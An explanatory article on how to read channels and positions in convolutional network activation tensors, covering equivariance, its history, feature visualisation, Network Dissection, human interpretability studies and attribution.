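# Channels and positions in convolutional networks: reading what a network detects and where

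## What do the numbers inside a convolutional layer stand for?

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images and other data that lie on a grid. It works in layers, each of which computes one array of numbers from another. The standard example is the image classifier, which takes a photograph and outputs a list of scores, one for each category it can assign, such as "labrador retriever" or "school bus". Engineers choose how to arrange the layers. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal constants, called weights, on a large set of labelled images until the highest score usually belongs to the right category.

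An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, often millions, between the photograph and the scores, and understanding how it reached its result requires working out what they mean. In a convolutional network, each convolutional layer produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents as a cube. Two of its axes run across the image, and the third runs through a list of patterns. People usually read a large number in the block as a sign that the network found a certain pattern at a certain place. Part of that interpretation follows from how the layer computes, but the rest is a claim about what training produces, which only experiments on trained networks can settle.

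### From pixels to the activation tensor

Princeton University's *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture notes, treats a colour image as a tensor (an array with several axes) of height H, width W and C channels, where C is 3 for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes such a tensor and computes another, often with many more channels.

A convolutional layer computes its output with kernels, which are small grids of weights, commonly 3×3, that it slides across the input. At each placement, the layer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. When the input has several channels, the kernel has a separate 3×3 grid for each, and the products from all the channels go into the same sum. So one kernel produces one flat grid of results, however many channels the input has. A layer with 64 kernels produces 64 such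 grids and stacks them along a new channel axis.

Most modern networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. Counting rows and columns from zero, one output value of a layer with 3×3 kernels is

$$A[i,j,k]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(u_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{a=0}^{2}\sum_{b=0}^{2}K_k[a,b,c]\;X[i+a,\;j+b,\;c]\Big)$$

Here X is the input, K_k is the k-th kernel and u_k its bias. The indices i and j give the row and column of the output, c runs over the input channels, and a and b run over the rows and columns of the kernel. (Mathematicians would call this operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. The difference has no consequence when training sets the weights.)

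The stride and the zero padding determine where the kernel is placed. The stride is the distance between neighbouring placements. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, and the output has about half as many rows and columns. Zero padding is a border of zeros around the input that lets the kernel be centred on pixels at the edge. Dumoulin and Visin's *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the output width as ⌊(n + 2p − m)/s⌋ + 1 for an input n pixels wide, a kernel m pixels wide, a stride of s and p zeros on each side. A 3×3 kernel with a stride of 1 and one zero on each side therefore preserves the size of its input.

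Many networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink each channel separately. A pooling layer slides a window across the channel as a convolution does, but it takes the maximum or the average of the numbers in the window instead of a weighted sum. Max pooling over 2×2 windows with a stride of 2 keeps one number in four.

The activation tensor is the block of numbers that a layer produces for one image. A channel map, also called a feature map or an activation map, is the H×W grid of numbers for one channel k across all positions. A position vector contains the numbers at one position (i, j), with one entry per channel. A neuron is one channel at one position, a single number, although some authors use the word for a whole channel. A tensor with 14 rows, 14 columns and 512 channels contains 512 channel maps, 196 position vectors and 100,352 neurons.

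### A worked example

The example is a 6×6 black-and-white image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, of a white post two pixels wide standing on the bottom edge. Of the two kernels beside it, the left one responds strongly where the image brightens from left to right, and the right one where it brightens from top to bottom.

```
image            vertical edge    horizontal edge
0 0 0 0 0 0      -1  0  1         -1 -1 -1
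0 0 0 0 0 0      -1  0  1          0  0  0
0 0 1 1 0 0      -1  0  1          1  1  1
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
```

With a stride of 1, no padding and biases of zero, each kernel fits in 4×4 placements. Consider the vertical-edge kernel at row 2, column 0 of the output. Its window covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 0 to 2 of the image, and each of those three rows reads 0 0 1. Each row contributes (−1)(0) + (0)(0) + (1)(1) = 1, so the sum is 3. Two columns further along, each row of the window reads 1 1 0 and contributes −1. The sum there is −3, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The same arithmetic at all sixteen placements gives the two channel maps:

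```
vertical edge    horizontal edge
1 1 0 0          1 2 2 1
2 2 0 0          1 2 2 1
3 3 0 0          0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0          0 0 0 0
```

The first map has large values along the left side of the post, and the second has large values along its top. Neither responds to the right side, where the picture goes from bright to dark. To detect that side, the layer would need a third kernel with the signs of the vertical-edge kernel reversed.

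The two maps form a 4×4×2 activation tensor, in which each position vector is a pair of numbers. At row 3, column 0 the pair is (3, 0), which indicates a vertical edge and no horizontal one. At row 1, column 1 the pair is (2, 2), and the window there is centred on the top left-hand pixel of the post, where the two edges meet.

Now move the post one pixel to the right, so that it fills columns 3 and 4 of the image, and run the same kernels again:

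```
vertical edge    horizontal edge
0 1 1 0          0 1 2 2
0 2 2 0          0 1 2 2
0 3 3 0          0 0 0 0
0 3 3 0          0 0 0 0
```

The only change in both maps is that every column has moved one place to the right, so the first column is now all zeros and the old last column is gone.

### One test at every position

The maps move with the post because the layer uses the same nine weights at every placement, which is called weight sharing. Each kernel is in effect a test for some arrangement of brightness or colour, and the layer runs every test at every position. The channel index therefore identifies the test, and the position index identifies where the layer ran it. In *What is not where*, Kelleher and Dobnik (2018) put the same idea in terms of neurons: neurons with the same weights compute the same function, so all the neurons in a channel map are copies of one detector, each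 covering its own patch of the image.

The exact property is shift equivariance. Let T_v be the operation that moves an image X by v rows and columns, and let f be a layer. The layer is equivariant if f(T_v X) = T_v f(X), meaning that shifting the image before applying the layer gives the same result as shifting the layer's output. It is invariant if f(T_v X) = f(X), meaning that the shift does not change the output. A classifier's final score should be roughly invariant, since whether a picture contains a dog does not depend on where the dog is. A channel map should be equivariant so that it preserves the dog's position.

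For a single input channel the proof takes one line. The shifted image has the value X[i − v₁, j − v₂] at position (i, j), so the layer computes

$$u+\sum_{a,b}K[a,b]\,X[i-v_1+a,\;j-v_2+b]$$

there, and this is exactly what it computed at (i − v₁, j − v₂) before the shift. The step works because neither u nor K depends on i or j. The ReLU does no damage, since it treats every number alike, and a stack of equivariant layers is equivariant too.

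The converse also holds, which left designers little choice about the architecture. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a textbook chapter, shows that a linear layer is equivariant to every shift only if its weights and bias are the same at every position. For example, a layer that connects eight inputs to eight outputs has 64 separate weights. If shifting the input must shift the output, each weight can depend only on the offset between its input and its output, which leaves 15 free weights. If each output may also depend only on the input at its own position and the two beside it, 3 remain. For a layer that maps a picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels to a grid of the same size, the same two steps reduce 10¹² weights to about four million and then to nine for a 3×3 kernel. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* shows that an equivariant layer must also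 apply the same nonlinearity and the same pooling window everywhere.

### From the cat's cortex to feature maps

The idea of repeating one test across the visual field came from physiology, before convolutional networks existed. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots and slits of light. One cell fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit in a certain part of the visual field. A horizontal slit through the same point had no effect because most of it fell on the flanking areas, where light suppressed the cell.

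Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on a larger sample of 303 cells in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They classified 233 as "simple", meaning that a map of the areas where light excited or inhibited the cell was enough to predict its response. In 17 of these, the map had one area of each kind, side by side, and the best stimulus was an edge lying exactly along the boundary between them. This is close to the vertical-edge kernel above, which has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. The remaining 70 cells were "complex". Many of these needed a line or edge at the right angle but tolerated large changes in its position. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell collects the output of several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions.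 They also concluded that the cortex covers each small region of the visual field many times, once for each orientation.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a working model in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). He sorted the model's cells into "cell-planes". All the cells in a plane have the same pattern of input weights, and only the location of their inputs differs. If a pattern moves, another cell in the same plane responds instead. A cell-plane is equivalent to a channel map. Fukushima also grouped cells by position. An "S-column" contains cells from every plane whose receptive fields lie at almost the same place. It is wider than a position vector, since in the first layers it included a 5×5 patch of each plane. The first layer of feature-extracting cells measured 16×16×24, and its cells passed their sums through the function now called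 the ReLU.

The Neocognitron's learning procedure enforced weight sharing. When a cell won the competition to learn from an image, the program strengthened its input connections and made the same change to every other cell in its plane. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether synapses in a real nervous system stay matched in this way. Weight sharing was a hypothesis about the brain, but the network could work even if the hypothesis was false.

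The modern form appeared in a network built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read handwritten zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) kept the alternation of feature-extracting and blurring layers but trained all the weights by back-propagation, which traces the output error back to each weight and adjusts it. The trained network misread 3.4% of the test characters. Its first layer had four feature maps of 24×24 units, and all 576 units in a map shared 26 weights, 25 for a 5×5 kernel and one for the bias. With weight sharing, the network had only 2,578 independent parameters for its 98,442 connections. They reasoned that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, and noted that "shifting the input will shift the result on the feature map".

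The switch to back-propagation also meant that designers knew every unit in a map would perform the same test, but not what that test would detect. Hubel and Wiesel had measured the preference of each cell they described, and the two kernels in the worked example detect edges because their weights were chosen for that purpose. In a network like Le Cun's, training adjusts the kernel weights to lower the error.

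### How far the guarantee reaches

The equivariance proof assumes a grid without borders and a stride of 1. Real images have edges, so a shifted pattern can leave the frame, and a kernel near the border covers padding instead of more of the scene. This affects the maps mainly near the edges, at least in the early layers.

Stride matters everywhere in the image. Suppose that a max-pooling layer with 2×2 windows and a stride of 2 follows the layer in the worked example. The bottom two rows of the vertical-edge map are both 3 3 0 0, and they pool to 3 0. After the one-pixel shift they are 0 3 3 0 and pool to 3 3. The pooled map gains a second strong response instead of moving, as though the edge had become wider. After a two-pixel shift the rows are 0 0 3 3 and pool to 0 3, which is the original result moved by one place. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025)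 states the general rule that a convolutional layer with a given stride is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of that stride. Strides multiply through a network, so after five layers with a stride of 2, equivariance is proven only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

Max pooling breaks shift equivariance because it discards positions. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits it into two steps: taking a maximum at every position, which preserves equivariance, and then keeping only every second result, which breaks it. Shifting the input can even produce pooled values that did not appear before the shift. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which pools in pairs to 1, 3, 5, but to 2, 4, 6 after a shift of one position.

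This visibly affects trained classifiers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) credits Azulay and Weiss with showing that very small shifts of the input can change a network's output substantially. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), the accuracy of modified classifiers from the VGG family peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride and dips in between. The remedy in the 2019 paper, blurring each map before subsampling it, reduces the problem. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are even harder to handle because, as *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out, even the ReLU can break equivariance for such shifts.

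A layer with a stride of 2 still shares weights. It applies the same kernel at every position it keeps, so each channel still applies one test, at any depth. But because the stride skips positions, a pattern may line up differently with the sampling grid depending on where it appears.

### Two hypotheses about trained networks

Besides a shared test, the usual reading of the activation tensor also assumes that each channel's test corresponds to a single pattern a person could recognise, such as a vertical edge, fur or a dog's snout. We call this the channel hypothesis. A channel that satisfies it is a detector, meaning that its high values reliably mark one pattern. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, describes it as the "big hypothesis" behind a line of research and illustrates it with a network in which channel 394 might detect skyscrapers and channel 121 dog snouts.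 The chapter also warns that real networks fit the hypothesis imperfectly.

Equivariance does not support this hypothesis, because it holds for any values of the weights. A kernel of random numbers still produces a map that shifts with the image. Adding the two kernels of the worked example weight by weight produces another valid kernel, which gives 3 on both a long vertical edge and a long horizontal one. Someone who saw only its channel map could not tell which kind of edge had produced a given response. In later layers, even the weights are hard to interpret by eye, because they apply to the previous layer's channels, not to pixels.

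The other assumption, the position hypothesis, is that the numbers at a position depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. People rely on it when they lay a channel map over a photograph and point to the bright spot. Equivariance does not guarantee this either. For example, a kernel could be 21 pixels wide, with every weight zero except the leftmost, which is 1. The layer would be exactly equivariant, but it would copy the image ten pixels to the right of where it belongs, because each neuron's value depends only on the pixel ten columns to the left of its window's centre.

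Small kernels rule out such a large displacement in a single layer. Weiler stresses that this locality is a design choice that does not follow from equivariance. Locality also weakens with depth. A neuron in the second layer depends on a 3×3 patch of first-layer positions, each with its own 3×3 window on the image. Its receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, is therefore 5×5 pixels. Deep in a classifier that region can be very large, and the architecture alone does not determine which part of it drives the response.

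Either hypothesis can be true while the other is false. A channel might respond only to dog snouts, even though its value at a given position depends on pixels on the far side of the image. Another channel might respond to snouts, car wheels and lettering, with each value depending only on the pixels beneath its position.

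## How do you find out what a channel detects?

Training determines what a channel detects, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They can search photographs for the ones that activate the channel most, generate an image that activates it even more, or compare its map with outlines people have drawn around objects. Each method produces a description of the channel, such as "fur" or "wheels". Later experiments measured how well the example images help people predict what a channel will respond to, with mixed results.

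### The strongest examples

The simplest method needs only the trained network and a large set of photographs. A program runs each photograph through the network, reduces the channel map to a single number, and sorts the photographs by that number. A person then looks at the top-ranked photographs and tries to say what they have in common. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) sorted photographs this way for InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images in a thousand categories, and averaged each channel map over all its positions.

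Taking the maximum instead of the average can give a different list. In the worked example, the vertical-edge map of the post has a maximum of 3 but an average of 1.125, because half of its entries are zero. An image covered in faint vertical stripes could have a higher average and a lower maximum. The maximum also occurs at a particular position, so the program can show just the receptive field of that neuron instead of the whole photograph.

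Even a patch can leave it unclear what a channel detects, because things that occur together often appear together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a channel sensitive to feathers. The images that activate it most would probably show birds, and a viewer could not tell whether the channel responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them.

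### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation tries to show whether a channel responds to, say, feathers or the whole bird by making an image from scratch. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The program starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the channel's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats.

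Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish several objectives. Let A(x) be the activation tensor that a layer produces for the image x. The objectives for a neuron and for a whole channel are

$$x^{*}_{\text{neuron}}=\arg\max_{x}A(x)[i,j,k]\qquad\qquad x^{*}_{\text{channel}}=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{i,j}A(x)[i,j,k]$$

The neuron objective rewards the pattern at only one place, while the channel objective rewards it everywhere and so tends to produce an image that repeats it. Both images should show the same pattern, apart from effects at the border, because all the neurons in a channel run the same test.

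Maximising these objectives directly mostly produces noise, an image full of fine patterns that activate the channel strongly but do not occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, though they trace part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the computed pixel changes. They also see a link with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. To learn how the channel responds to photographs, the program has to favour images with some of the structure of photographs, which is called regularisation.

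One way to regularise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the only patterns that build up are those that still activate the channel after such changes. The strongest regularisation uses a second model that has learned what real photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the channel and which from the second model.

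For most of their images, Olah and colleagues relied on random movements. Each of 2,560 steps shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Their program also adjusted the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, instead of individual pixels.

An optimised image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a channel. The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimise several images together and reward differences between them. For each image a, the program computes a table G_a whose entry for channels p and q is the sum over all positions of A[i,j,p]·A[i,j,q]. The table records which channels are active together, regardless of where. The program then adds this term to the objective:

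$$C=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}$$

For one InceptionV1 channel, the plain method produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly supported this reading, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Diverse images can also make a channel harder to describe, as with one whose images showed cats, foxes and cars.

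### Network Dissection

A person still has to look at these pictures and name what they show. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. It combined several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program then added a colour name for every pixel. The combined set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts.

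For each channel k, the program first collects its values at every position in every Broden image and finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed. Next, it enlarges each channel map to the resolution of the concept outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values. Every pixel at or above the threshold goes into a mask M_k(x). Finally, the program compares this mask with the outline L_c(x) of each concept c, using the intersection over union:

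$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars count pixels, and the sums run over the images with labels of the same type as c. If a mask covers 100 pixels, a concept covers 300, and they share 80, the union is 320 pixels and the score is 0.25. The channel takes the name of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

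A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. When the mask and the concept cover equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. The cutoff is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each covered 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. The score also depends on how common the concept is. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the mask covers its usual 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the whole mask lies inside the concept.

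A channel can be a useful detector even when its IoU is low. The later study *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of a scene classifier that overlapped with airplanes at an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a threshold on the channel's peak value separated ImageNet's airplane photographs from the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The network had learned scene categories such as "runway" and "hangar" without ever being given the label "airplane".

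Network Dissection also relies on the position hypothesis. When it enlarges a map, it places each value at the centre of that neuron's receptive field. A channel that responded only to snouts but registered them somewhere else in the map would get a low score.

### Detectors by layer and by network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares the automatic names with human ones for AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. The network was trained here to recognise scenes. People wrote short descriptions of each channel after seeing its strongest patches, and other people judged whether the descriptions fitted. The first rows of the table count the channels that passed this check, by type. The last two rows give the share of human and automatic descriptions of those channels that raters accepted.

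| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Channels people could interpret | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Object parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
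| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic names accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour detectors are the most common type in the first layer, and object detectors are the most common in the last. People could interpret about three quarters of the last layer's channels. The automatic names fit worst in the first layer, for which Broden has few suitable words. People and the program also disagree about channels in higher layers. For one channel in the fourth layer, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk".

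The 2020 study found a similar pattern in VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers that was also trained on scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a 1% threshold and a segmentation model instead of human outlines. The channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8.

Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting the concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects. The training task also affects which kinds of detectors a network has. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no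 colour detectors, since it never received colour as input.

Counting concepts instead of channels matters because many channels get the same name. *Learned Features* reports 91 dog channels among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. Another 193 matched no concept. Some of those may respond to a pattern that Broden has no label for, and others to no single pattern, but you can't tell which from the score.

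### Can people use the results?

If a set of images explains a channel, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing participants nine images that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and nine that produced its lowest values. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

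In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In the second experiment, with 23 participants, photographs again led to better results. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 64% for visualisations. Experts did no better than lay participants, and channels chosen for their clarity did not give significantly better results than random ones.

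The visualisations helped, since people who saw no reference images performed close to chance. The photographs helped even more, which was a surprise because they were meant only as a baseline. The test images were also photographs, which may have given the reference photographs an advantage, but the paper argues that the purpose of the explanation is to predict responses to photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each. In the convolutional networks, a unit is a channel. Two others were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. Accuracy with photographs was about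 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

Some of this accuracy probably comes from elimination. If one of the two photographs resembles the low-value examples, a participant can reject it without knowing what excites the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. When the 2023 results are measured against these baselines instead of 50%, the transformer moves ahead of the ResNet.

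The 2026 study therefore used tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. It tested six vision transformers, using directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Participants saw a visualisation and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where a direction was active. They then either clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph, or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

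Median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance. All four general-purpose models in the study, including DINOv2, scored below that supervised transformer, which was the same size. Scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified images, but a sample of six models is too small to detect anything except a very strong relationship. People writing descriptions were most confident about DINOv2, yet their descriptions agreed with one another least for that model. These results show that feeling you understand a feature is weak evidence that you do, although they are not measurements of convolutional channels.

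### Below the strongest activations

Nine photographs out of 50,000 are less than 0.02% of the set. Borowski and colleagues also took their test photographs from the extremes, and the one that excited the channel ranked between 91st and 110th. A description of the channel could fit all of these images and still fail for the many more that excite it moderately.

On two of their networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images the same but drew the test photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance when the references were feature visualisations. The activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so there was no obvious sign that the strongest photographs were a separate group. People who had seen only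 the extremes had learned much less about the unit than their scores on the strongest photographs suggested.

Network Dissection only partly avoids this problem. It checks a channel against the whole dataset, which can show that a consistent-looking set of top images is misleading. For example, when Zhou and colleagues mixed channels at random, some mixtures had top images that all seemed to show heads, but across the dataset those mixtures overlapped with heads less than the images suggested. However, the method still discards everything below the top 0.5% of values.

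*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one channel of InceptionV1 across its whole range of activations. The channel is active in about 11% of cases, so a threshold at the top 0.5% would exclude more than 95% of its positive values. The images that activated it most strongly contained clear curves at a particular angle. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned, and values near zero before the ReLU usually came from straight lines or images without arcs. Many of the images with the strongest activations were clocks, so a person who saw only those images might have called the channel a clock detector.

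Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the channel's values. Clear curves accounted for most of the strong activations, but strong activations are rare. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that a value of 10 that occurs once counts as much as a value of 1 that occurs ten times. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total, much less than the top images alone would suggest. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. There is some support for labelling errors, because tracing the activations back to the previous layer revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

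### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualisation has a further problem: the images it produces are unlike anything the network normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to build networks whose visualisations are wrong. Suppose that f is the value of a unit that responds to feathers and d the value of one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs e, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the new unit computes

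$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d-ke)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f-k(1-e)\big)$$

For a photograph, the large constant pushes the first term to zero, and the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the constant removes the second term, so feature visualisation produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method used extra filters that stay inactive unless the activation is higher than any photograph produces. It made all 512 channels in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

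The paper also tests ordinary networks, since it acknowledges that few people would sabotage their own. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate similar channels to those photographs. The test compares the two sets of activations layer by layer, using the similarity between two photographs of the same category as the upper limit. Visualisations and photographs took largely different paths through the network. The paper also proves that no one can guarantee a visualisation's reliability without already knowing a good deal about the network.

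This is a serious objection to relying on visualisations alone, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make them useless. People could not have reached 82% accuracy in the first human test if visualisations were unrelated to responses to photographs. The sabotaged unit would also be easy to detect, because the photographs that activate it most strongly would show feathers while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Agreement between photographs and visualisations is better evidence than either alone, since photographs can mislead when two things always appear together and visualisations can mislead because they are unnatural.

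Drawn images provide another check, since the researcher controls what is in them. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves and varied their angle and radius. Some curves raised the channel's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and the curves that excited it most matched the angle and curvature in its visualisation. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Corners excited the channel less than curves did, but the response grew as they became rounder. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also used drawn patterns to help characterise channels that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. Those channels often respond at the edges of objects, but they also respond to a change in detail where there is no edge, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong name.

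The evidence for the curve channel is unusually thorough, but it covers only one of the network's thousands of channels, and one only a few layers from the image. Even for this channel, the drawn curves revealed a weakness that the photographs had not. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change its response by several standard deviations.

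## What does each way of slicing the activations show, and what does it lose?

Once people know roughly what each channel responds to, they can try to interpret the activation tensor of a single photograph. A 14×14×512 tensor has 100,352 neurons, too many to inspect one by one, so people look at either all the channels at one position or all the positions of one channel. They often reduce each of these slices to a single number. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents interactive displays for exploring InceptionV1 both ways, and argues that each kind of slice misses important information.

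### A picture for each position

The first display is a "semantic dictionary". The user points at a place in the photograph, and the program lists the most active channels there, strongest first, showing each channel's feature visualisation instead of its index. If the user points at a dog's ear, one picture might resemble a floppy ear and another fur.

The article argues for pictures over words because words hide distinctions. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would lose those differences.

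The program can also make one picture for the whole position vector. Feature visualisation then looks for an image that produces a vector h pointing in the same direction as the photograph's vector v. The usual objective is the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, got better pictures by giving more weight to the angle between the vectors:

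$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

For example, suppose v is (1, 1), so two channels are equally active. An image that produces (10, 0) has a dot product of 10 with v, and one that produces (4, 4) has a dot product of 8. The first image scores higher under the plain objective, although it excites only one of the two channels. With n = 2, the first image scores 5 and the second scores 8.

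Repeating this at every position gives a grid of pictures laid out like the photograph. For a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, the grids show simple combinations of edges in early layers, and ears, snouts, heads and legs in later ones.

These pictures show how active the channels are relative to each other, but not how active they are overall. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) produce the same picture, so a faint response to a blank wall could look as vivid as a strong response to a face. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore scales the area of each cell by the length of its vector, so (0.3, 0.4) would get a tenth of the area of (3, 4).

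The scaled grid shows what the network detected and how strongly, but not whether any of it affected the classification. For example, the network could strongly detect grass behind a dog even if the grass had no effect on the predicted breed.

### Estimating the effect on a class

Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to a class score, meaning the number that the network computes for a category before converting the scores into probabilities. Let s_c be the score for class c. The article multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score rises as that activation increases:

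$$E_c[i,j,k]=A[i,j,k]\cdot\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A[i,j,k]}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 4 and each extra unit of activation would raise the class score by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 2. A negative contribution means that the neuron lowered the score.

The attributions form a block of the same shape as the activation tensor, and there are two obvious ways to add them up:

$$P_c[i,j]=\sum_k E_c[i,j,k]\qquad\qquad Q_c[k]=\sum_{i,j}E_c[i,j,k]$$

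P_c sums the values across channels at each position, which gives a heatmap of the places that supported the class. Q_c sums the values across positions for each channel, which gives a ranking of detectors.

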